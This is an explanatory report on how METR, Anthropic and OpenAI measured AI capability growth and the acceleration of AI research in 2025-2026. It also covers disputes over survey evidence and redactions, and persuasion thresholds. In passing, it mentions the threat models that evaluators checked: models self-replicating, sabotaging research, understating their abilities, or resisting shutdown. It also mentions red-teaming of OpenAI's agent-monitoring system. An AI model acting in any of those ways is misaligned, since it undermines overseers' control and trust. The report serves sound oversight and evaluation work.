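Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The curve through those two points has β = 1 and h = 60 minutes, because 1 ÷ (1 + 15/60) is 80% and 1 ÷ (1 + 240/60) is 20%. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore one hour, even though it attempted no one-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

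A time horizon measures how difficult the work is, and models usually finish it several times faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the project, such as freelancers or new employees, and the tasks have clear instructions and are scored automatically. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore could not necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

METR's estimates rose about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, in just under three years.

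| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026, to selected organisations | At least 16 hours |

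The first five estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. They predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The estimate for Mythos Preview has a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so a few lucky or unlucky results could change the estimate a lot. METR called measurements in this range "unstable" and stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours. It still thought its tasks could distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known models at the time.

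The time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on which tasks were included. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were probably legitimate.

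The human completion times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It thought about one in five of the estimates it relied on was wrong by more than a factor of four. Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR had little confidence in that range.

The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the estimate. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it. For a model near the limit of the test, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises the estimated horizon. METR tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two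 hours.

Most of these changes left the estimate within its already wide confidence interval. The time horizons are good evidence that models improved quickly, but they don't reliably show whether Opus 4.6 could do seven hours of work or twelve.

### METR's conclusions on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR spent three weeks testing GPT-5's reasoning model before its release in August 2025. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, using an older set of tasks. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, survive and copy itself without human help, sabotage research, or seriously mislead researchers about its abilities. It expected this to remain true after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

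OpenAI placed GPT-5's reasoning model below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's tests included 20 problems from its own research, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. The model scored 2% on these problems, higher than OpenAI's earlier models.

OpenAI and METR both reached reassuring conclusions, but they used different standards. OpenAI's framework defines High as help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Few people would become ten times as productive with one such assistant, so a model could reach High long before it worried METR. METR's findings are therefore consistent with OpenAI's rating but don't confirm it.

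METR also looked further ahead, because a company can use a model for its own research, or have it stolen, before releasing it. METR pointed out that if it had found a serious danger from such use or theft in GPT-5, the best time to add protections would already have passed. Testing just before release is too late for these dangers unless the evaluator also considers what the company will build next.

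In November, METR applied this approach to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It projected the trend in OpenAI's models forward six months, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI used similar models internally before release. The 97.5th percentile of its projections was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give less than 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either a tenfold speed-up or independent survival.

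METR argued that a model can't make you ten times as fast if reviewing and correcting its code takes more than a tenth of the time you would need to write it yourself, so a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation with very little checking. METR had also seen models solve hour-long coding tasks and then make disastrous mistakes stocking a vending machine.

OpenAI again rated the model below High for self-improvement, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the same rating in February 2026.

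Other companies' models soon used up much of METR's margin. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March. The forecast covered only OpenAI's models, so these results don't refute it. METR had also changed its tasks since making the forecast, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. But the top of Mythos Preview's confidence interval was far above the 20 hours that METR had treated as an upper bound.

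METR's assessments of OpenAI's models also relied on the company's cooperation. OpenAI assured METR that it knew of no evidence contradicting the results and had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. METR did not independently verify these statements. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before METR could publish it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a later pilot, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

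### Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that automated research could upset the balance of power within or between countries, or help AI systems with dangerous goals take control. It thought the stakes might be higher than for any other danger in the report. But it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low because it judged that the model was not close to being able to fully automate research. It focused on AI research, the field it knew best, as an early indicator for other fields.

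Anthropic's task-based tests no longer supported this judgement well. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal machine-learning set. It scored 0.613 on another set, which resembled the work of Anthropic's own researchers. A score below 0.6 would have helped rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, but Anthropic could no longer use the test for that purpose. The test's designer had chosen the 0.6 threshold by judgement, so narrowly passing it doesn't show that the model was as good as a researcher.

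Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving. It estimated, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady for about a year.

The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the tools and software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Staff said the model could not manage ambiguous projects lasting a week and lacked the organisational knowledge needed to set priorities.

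They also estimated how much the model had raised their productivity. The median answer was a 100% increase, or twice as much work, but answers ranged from 30% to 700%. The spread may partly reflect differences between jobs, but it also suggests that at least some people found the effect hard to judge.

### METR's objections

METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May 2026. It sorted its objections into minor issues, significant issues that add meaningful uncertainty, and critical issues that would change the conclusion. METR found no critical issues, but said it would probably have rated some as critical without other evidence about the model.

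The most damaging problem was the answer options. The lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same result. A 40% chance of replacing entry-level researchers within three months would be poor support for calling the risk very low.

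Anthropic had also misreported one answer. Five of the 16 people initially chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic counted this person as a no, and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

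METR considered this a significant issue in its original review. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it also wrote an updated review without the objection, but it recommends that readers use the original.

The follow-up may have introduced its own bias. Anthropic singled out people whose answers implied more risk, so any answers that changed were likely to shift toward lower risk. METR rated this a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

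The survey's wording could have had a similar effect. Its title referred to ASL-4, the next safety level in Anthropic's policy, and its opening told staff that their answers would be a main input to ruling that level "out or in". The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might encourage people to understate what the model could do.

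The small sample was another minor issue. Even if the 15 respondents had been chosen at random, up to about 18% of the company's technical staff could have disagreed with them, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would have narrowed that range, but with the same answer choices it still could not have distinguished a 1% chance from a 49% chance.

METR's doubts about staff surveys came partly from its own research. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects. They took 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. The trial was small, with 16 programmers and 246 tasks, according to *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025).

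If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overestimated Opus 4.6, and the real risk would have been lower than their answers implied. But METR was also worried about staff's predictions of how capable the model could become with better tools, and some staff may have had little time to use it. People who misjudge their own speed with a familiar tool may be no better at making such predictions, and their errors could go in either direction.

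METR also had significant objections to the argument itself. Anthropic had considered only whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate research, but a model could greatly speed up research without doing so. Suppose researchers spend 80% of their time running experiments and 20% deciding what to study. A model that ran all the experiments almost instantly would make research about five times as fast, even though people still decided what to study.

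Anthropic's own definition of the danger covers this possibility, since its recommendations for the industry apply to models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not meet this definition, but a survey about replacing entry-level employees is mainly evidence about full automation. The staff's productivity estimates were more relevant to dramatic acceleration, but METR's doubts about self-reporting applied equally to them.

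METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly that models would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or hacking. Anthropic had assumed this, and METR thought it was probably true.

### Why METR still agreed that the risk was very low

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that was not in Anthropic's report. METR had its own measurements of Opus 4.6, and people had used the model for months without anyone credibly reporting in public that it had automated an important area of research. Unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence to reach its conclusion. METR said it would "likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report.

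Anthropic had in effect claimed that the risk was very low and that its evidence was enough to establish this. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence insufficient. Both thought the model was below the level of concern, so neither was ahead of the other in judging it hazardous.

The disagreement still matters, because a poor method that correctly finds a weak model safe can also miss a dangerous one. Anthropic's survey could have produced an equally reassuring result if staff had thought the model had a 40% chance of replacing their junior colleagues. A company using that survey would have had little warning as its models approached the threshold.

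Part of METR's evidence, months of public experience with Opus 4.6, also came too late to have justified Anthropic's decision. Anthropic was already using the model internally when it released it. Public experience is also imperfect evidence, because a company whose research had sped up dramatically might not disclose it.

METR had been more satisfied with Anthropic's evidence the previous autumn. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the evidence rigorous enough to support Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage. (In March 2026, METR (2026) also reviewed the company's sabotage report on Opus 4.6.) The two subjects are different, but in 2025 Anthropic could point out that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. That argument is much harder to make about a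 model with a time horizon of around 12 hours.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the section on automated research, but did not use that right or remove anything. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

METR recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording, and either let staff give any percentage or add an option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested metrics that might show earlier that research is speeding up, such as how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.

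By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, and METR stated that its conclusion did not apply to that model. METR also had less outside evidence about Mythos Preview, because few outsiders could use it and METR's own tasks could barely measure its capabilities.

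## Whether models of mid-2026 had reached the AI research thresholds

METR's May 2026 review covered Anthropic's models only up to Claude Opus 4.6. On 5 November, METR published two studies of later models. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed a threshold that the company said they had not reached. It also estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Anthropic broadly agreed with that estimate, but it had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders could not check much of the case.

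### How Anthropic defined the threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research described what a model could do: "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. By July, the policy described how fast the company was moving. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sums up the new definition in two conditions:

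- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The automation of AI research is a plausible explanation, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Suppose an index of the company's best models rose by 10 points a year before AI contributed much, and now rises by 20. The first condition is met, but the second might not be if the company had also started expanding its training computers much faster.

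METR had complained in May that a survey about replacing junior staff could miss a large speed-up that stopped short of full automation. The new definition avoids this problem, since a company could double its pace without replacing anyone. But a rate of progress takes months to measure, so a company that waited for a clear trend would not learn that it had crossed the threshold until long afterwards. Letting expectations count helps with the delay but makes the decision depend partly on a forecast.

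METR's review refers to Anthropic's "early warning threshold". This is most likely the same doubling, because Anthropic measured itself against that in August. The company is worried about a broader danger, automated research in any field, including weapons. In February it had treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. So its models could cross the early warning threshold while the risk of a catastrophe was still low.

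### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from automated research to be low. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. AI assistance had made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not believe it had doubled the speed.

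Anthropic was less sure of this than it had been in February because its best task-based tests had saturated, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is, notes. The commentary says the rating stayed at "low", but Anthropic had called the risk very low in February, so the August rating was higher.

METR also read a private version of the report, which was more equivocal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of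 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both versions can be true, since a company whose best guess is just under two can honestly say it doesn't think it has reached two. But someone who read only the public sentence could easily have pictured a factor of 1.3 and would have had little reason to think the threshold was close. The private sentence effectively meant that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling, and it would have counted as a precautionary flag if the company had published it.

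In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz still credited the company with voluntarily disclosing a lot of information, some of it alarming.

### METR's verdict on the July models

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but disagreed about the early-warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly crossed by that date.

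METR said only that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, which is a weaker claim than saying they probably had. Developers had taken similar precautionary positions on biology and hacking, but here, on the public record, an outside evaluator treated the threshold as possibly reached when the developer, Anthropic, had not. Anthropic came close to METR's position that week, when it stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports.

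But Anthropic had already written down much the same doubt in August, and METR worked from the company's own figures. METR's contribution was a public statement, made 83 days after the Risk Report and 113 days after the date the report covered.

### How METR measured the acceleration

The second study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how fast the company's AI research and development was progressing by the autumn. The news site Bot Mutiny published a detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

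The main public evidence is an index called AECI. This is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the general index that Epoch AI had adapted to measure hacking. METR compared two slopes:

acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 ÷ points gained per month from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was 1.9, so twelve months produced about as much progress as 23 months would have at the old pace. Other choices gave quite different results.

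| Analysis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Months of progress at the old pace in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | 24 (16 to 36) |

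The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the result. According to Brinsa, it covers the error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Varying the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower, at 1.4, when it included every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case 1.9 may exaggerate the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

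A lasting change of pace is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. Suppose a company's index rises one point a month, except for a one-time jump of six extra points from one exceptional model. Over that year it gains 18 points instead of 12, so its pace appears to have risen by half, but the next year it gains 12 again. Only later models can show which has happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's newer, unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend.

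Mowshowitz also traced how the estimate had grown. About six weeks earlier, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. A later system card gave about 1.7, and METR's figure with the internal models was 1.9. Some well-informed outsiders had expected far less, including Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling for her article and had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

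Most of the METR team concluded that the true figure was around two. They relied partly on the AECI analysis and partly on evidence they could not publish. The AECI analysis alone supports a speedup much more strongly than it supports a doubling of speed.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

The threshold's second condition concerns what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

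Some of the help was mundane. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each would take a day or two to set up, but that with AI they now tried many more ideas. METR found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

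The 80% figure leaves some doubt about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the original pace. Anthropic was therefore slightly short of the threshold if it is read strictly, as requiring AI to supply the whole doubling, but had reached it if AI only has to be a plausible main cause.

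METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The policy's ratio would be lower than METR's if Anthropic had an especially fast spell in that period, and probably higher if AI was already helping noticeably in 2025.

Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she took no part in the study and saw only the public version. Her reading is reasonable if METR's central estimates are right, though METR did not state it as a finding.

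### What a doubling would imply about researchers

Cotra also argued that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

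Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done, so the work has to speed up 4 to 9 times to make discovery 2 to 3 times faster. New ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate for October was about 10 times.

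In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff had given a similar average estimate, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. The agreement is weak evidence. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and in its own earlier trial programmers had believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Cotra's figure is also sensitive to its starting assumptions. If progress were 1.4 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast, and algorithms had previously supplied half of it, the same steps (leaving out the allowance for harder ideas) would give a speed-up in researchers' work of only about 3 times.

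METR argued in 2025 that a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation, and its finding about the limits of autonomous work suggests that Anthropic had not automated that much. Either researchers can gain more from partial automation than METR used to think, or Cotra's estimate is too high.

In July, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, tried to infer the speed-up from the amount of code written at Anthropic. The company's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Using several standard economic models, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that a line of code was worth as much as before, which is doubtful if agents write longer programs than people do. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the calculation.

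Cotra's larger worry was that the acceleration would compound, with each generation of models helping to build the next one sooner. Another limit, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, could prevent this. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the study, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

### What Anthropic redacted

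METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both reports, and in the acceleration study it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep competitors from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The report includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

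Readers can compare METR's figure of 1.9 with Anthropic's earlier published estimates and see how much it changes under other assumptions. The other half of the threshold, that AI caused most of the acceleration, is harder to check because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing it. METR acknowledged that this leaves the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR's independence therefore matters a great deal. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Bot Mutiny also reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR pointed out that it could lose future access to companies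 if it criticised redactions.

Earlier reviews had lost much less to redaction. METR said the report on its spring pilot with four developers left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any of it, but made no redactions. The review used only Anthropic's written report, whereas the acceleration study drew on scores for unreleased models and internal training data. This deeper access gave METR better evidence, but METR could publish less of it because such information is much more valuable to a competitor.

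The arrangement went beyond what Anthropic had promised. Its policy earlier in 2026 required outside review only if a report was significantly redacted and covered a model past the automated-research threshold. If Cotra is right about the threshold, Anthropic's next report could well meet those conditions.

### Anthropic's reply

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic did not immediately comment when the studies came out. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, then replied on X. According to Brinsa, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research but it was "hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially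 sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for the full report on 27 November. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify those conclusions, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

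In the letter, White comes close to conceding that the threshold has been met. White repeats METR's findings that progress is occurring at "around twice the rate" of the earlier period and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. These findings closely match the policy's two conditions, but White does not mention the threshold.

The committee's chair replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish a report, but does not prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This is a fair answer to the reason Anthropic gave, since other developers would not benefit if the committee kept the report secret. But independent researchers would still be unable to check the analysis,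 and the committee would probably need technical advisers to make use of it.

### Checkable tasks and judgement

METR measured acceleration on well-specified tasks, but much research is not well specified. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, updated METR's time horizons with longer and more open-ended tasks.

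The models were still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year. Opus 4.6 had managed tasks of about 12 hours in February, and at that rate the length would reach about 45 hours by Astra's release in September.

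The models did badly on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers. This works well in mathematics and coding, but is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

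These results make full automation of AI research look further off than the time horizons alone suggest. They are weaker evidence against the doubling, because a company can speed up its research by running many more experiments while people still decide which are worth running.

METR also tried to measure the speed-up directly in a pilot published on 30 November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

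This figure resembles the estimates of Anthropic's overall pace, but it compares two models released about four months apart, so it does not show how much either would help someone who had been working without AI. It also comes from one task with an easily measured goal, the kind models do best. And because it counts only the time people were actively working, it does not show how much calendar time was saved. The design is still clearly better than asking staff how much faster they feel.

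### OpenAI's research figures and its self-improvement rating

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer would. A model can reach the Critical level by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, falls somewhere between these levels, so a company could pass it and still be well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

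OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex below High in February 2026. In September it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". That announcement is compatible with the rating, because an intern is a lower standard than the mid-career engineer used to define High.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) gave more detailed figures. When staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

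On these numbers alone, an agent falls short of a mid-career engineer, because it fails at more than half of half-day tasks. But a researcher can run dozens of agents at once and discard the failures, which isn't how anyone works with a human assistant. The spending points towards High, since $2,400 a day comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days, but it shows only how much researchers used AI. OpenAI's definition concerns the total benefit to researchers, which neither the success rate nor the spending measures.

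By METR's usual standard, a 50% success rate, the best models could do tasks of about a week. In the same figures, OpenAI's agents came near that rate on real research tasks of two to four hours, a tenth to a twentieth as long. Part of the gap may exist because METR times its tasks using people who are new to the project and therefore slow. OpenAI's staff may also keep the easiest jobs for simpler tools. But METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which everyday research often lacks. Faisal reports that OpenAI found the same weakness in judgement in its own data.

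### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend on staff being willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely staff could do so. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) covers both sides.

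The three rejected the company's account and accused it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

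METR had a working relationship with OpenAI at the time. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent three weeks that summer looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found several, and that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the live system.

The two accounts of the firings could both be true, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share information that company policy forbids sharing. Whether that happened depends on what the three employees disclosed and what OpenAI had authorised them to share, and neither is public.

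## Persuasion: outside evidence without a common company threshold

From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI treated persuasion as one of four possible sources of catastrophe, then dropped the category. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later, and Anthropic's policy has no such threshold. In outside experiments since then, chatbots have changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters. But most of the effect wore off within months, and a chatbot that argued covertly during everyday use had very little influence.

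### OpenAI's rating and its removal

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model by the kind of human persuasion it could supply at almost no cost.

| Rating | Comparable human persuasion |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | An opinion piece from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a typical person |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Enough to convince "almost anyone" to act against their natural interest |

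OpenAI's only explanation of a country-wide change agent was that a model this persuasive could dramatically affect elections. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI to reach the top of the scale early. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes him predicting "superhuman persuasion" well before superhuman general intelligence.

In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion risk, though only "marginally". The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that the model's articles and chatbots on political topics were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but were more persuasive in 3 of 12 cases. OpenAI rated the model's voice mode Low. In a survey of more than 3,800 people, the model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. The model's effect had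 almost disappeared a week later.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework on 15 April 2025. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said persuasion did not fit these criteria, but not which ones it failed. It also said many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It would instead rely on its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its rules for how models behave, and its investigations of misuse.

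The explanation concerns severity, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the 2023 framework used nearly the same definition and included persuasion, so OpenAI seems to have changed its mind about persuasion more than about what counts as severe. It also left persuasion out of its new "Research Categories", which cover capabilities that don't meet the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm, although it said it would keep studying persuasion.

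Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. A commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was considering only "mundane and reversible" forms of persuasion, and argued that the threat would not stay that way.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind (2025) added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) defines the level as covering models that "could be misused to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations that the company has identified. The level is narrower than OpenAI's old category in one respect, because a model could be very persuasive about everyday matters without reaching it.

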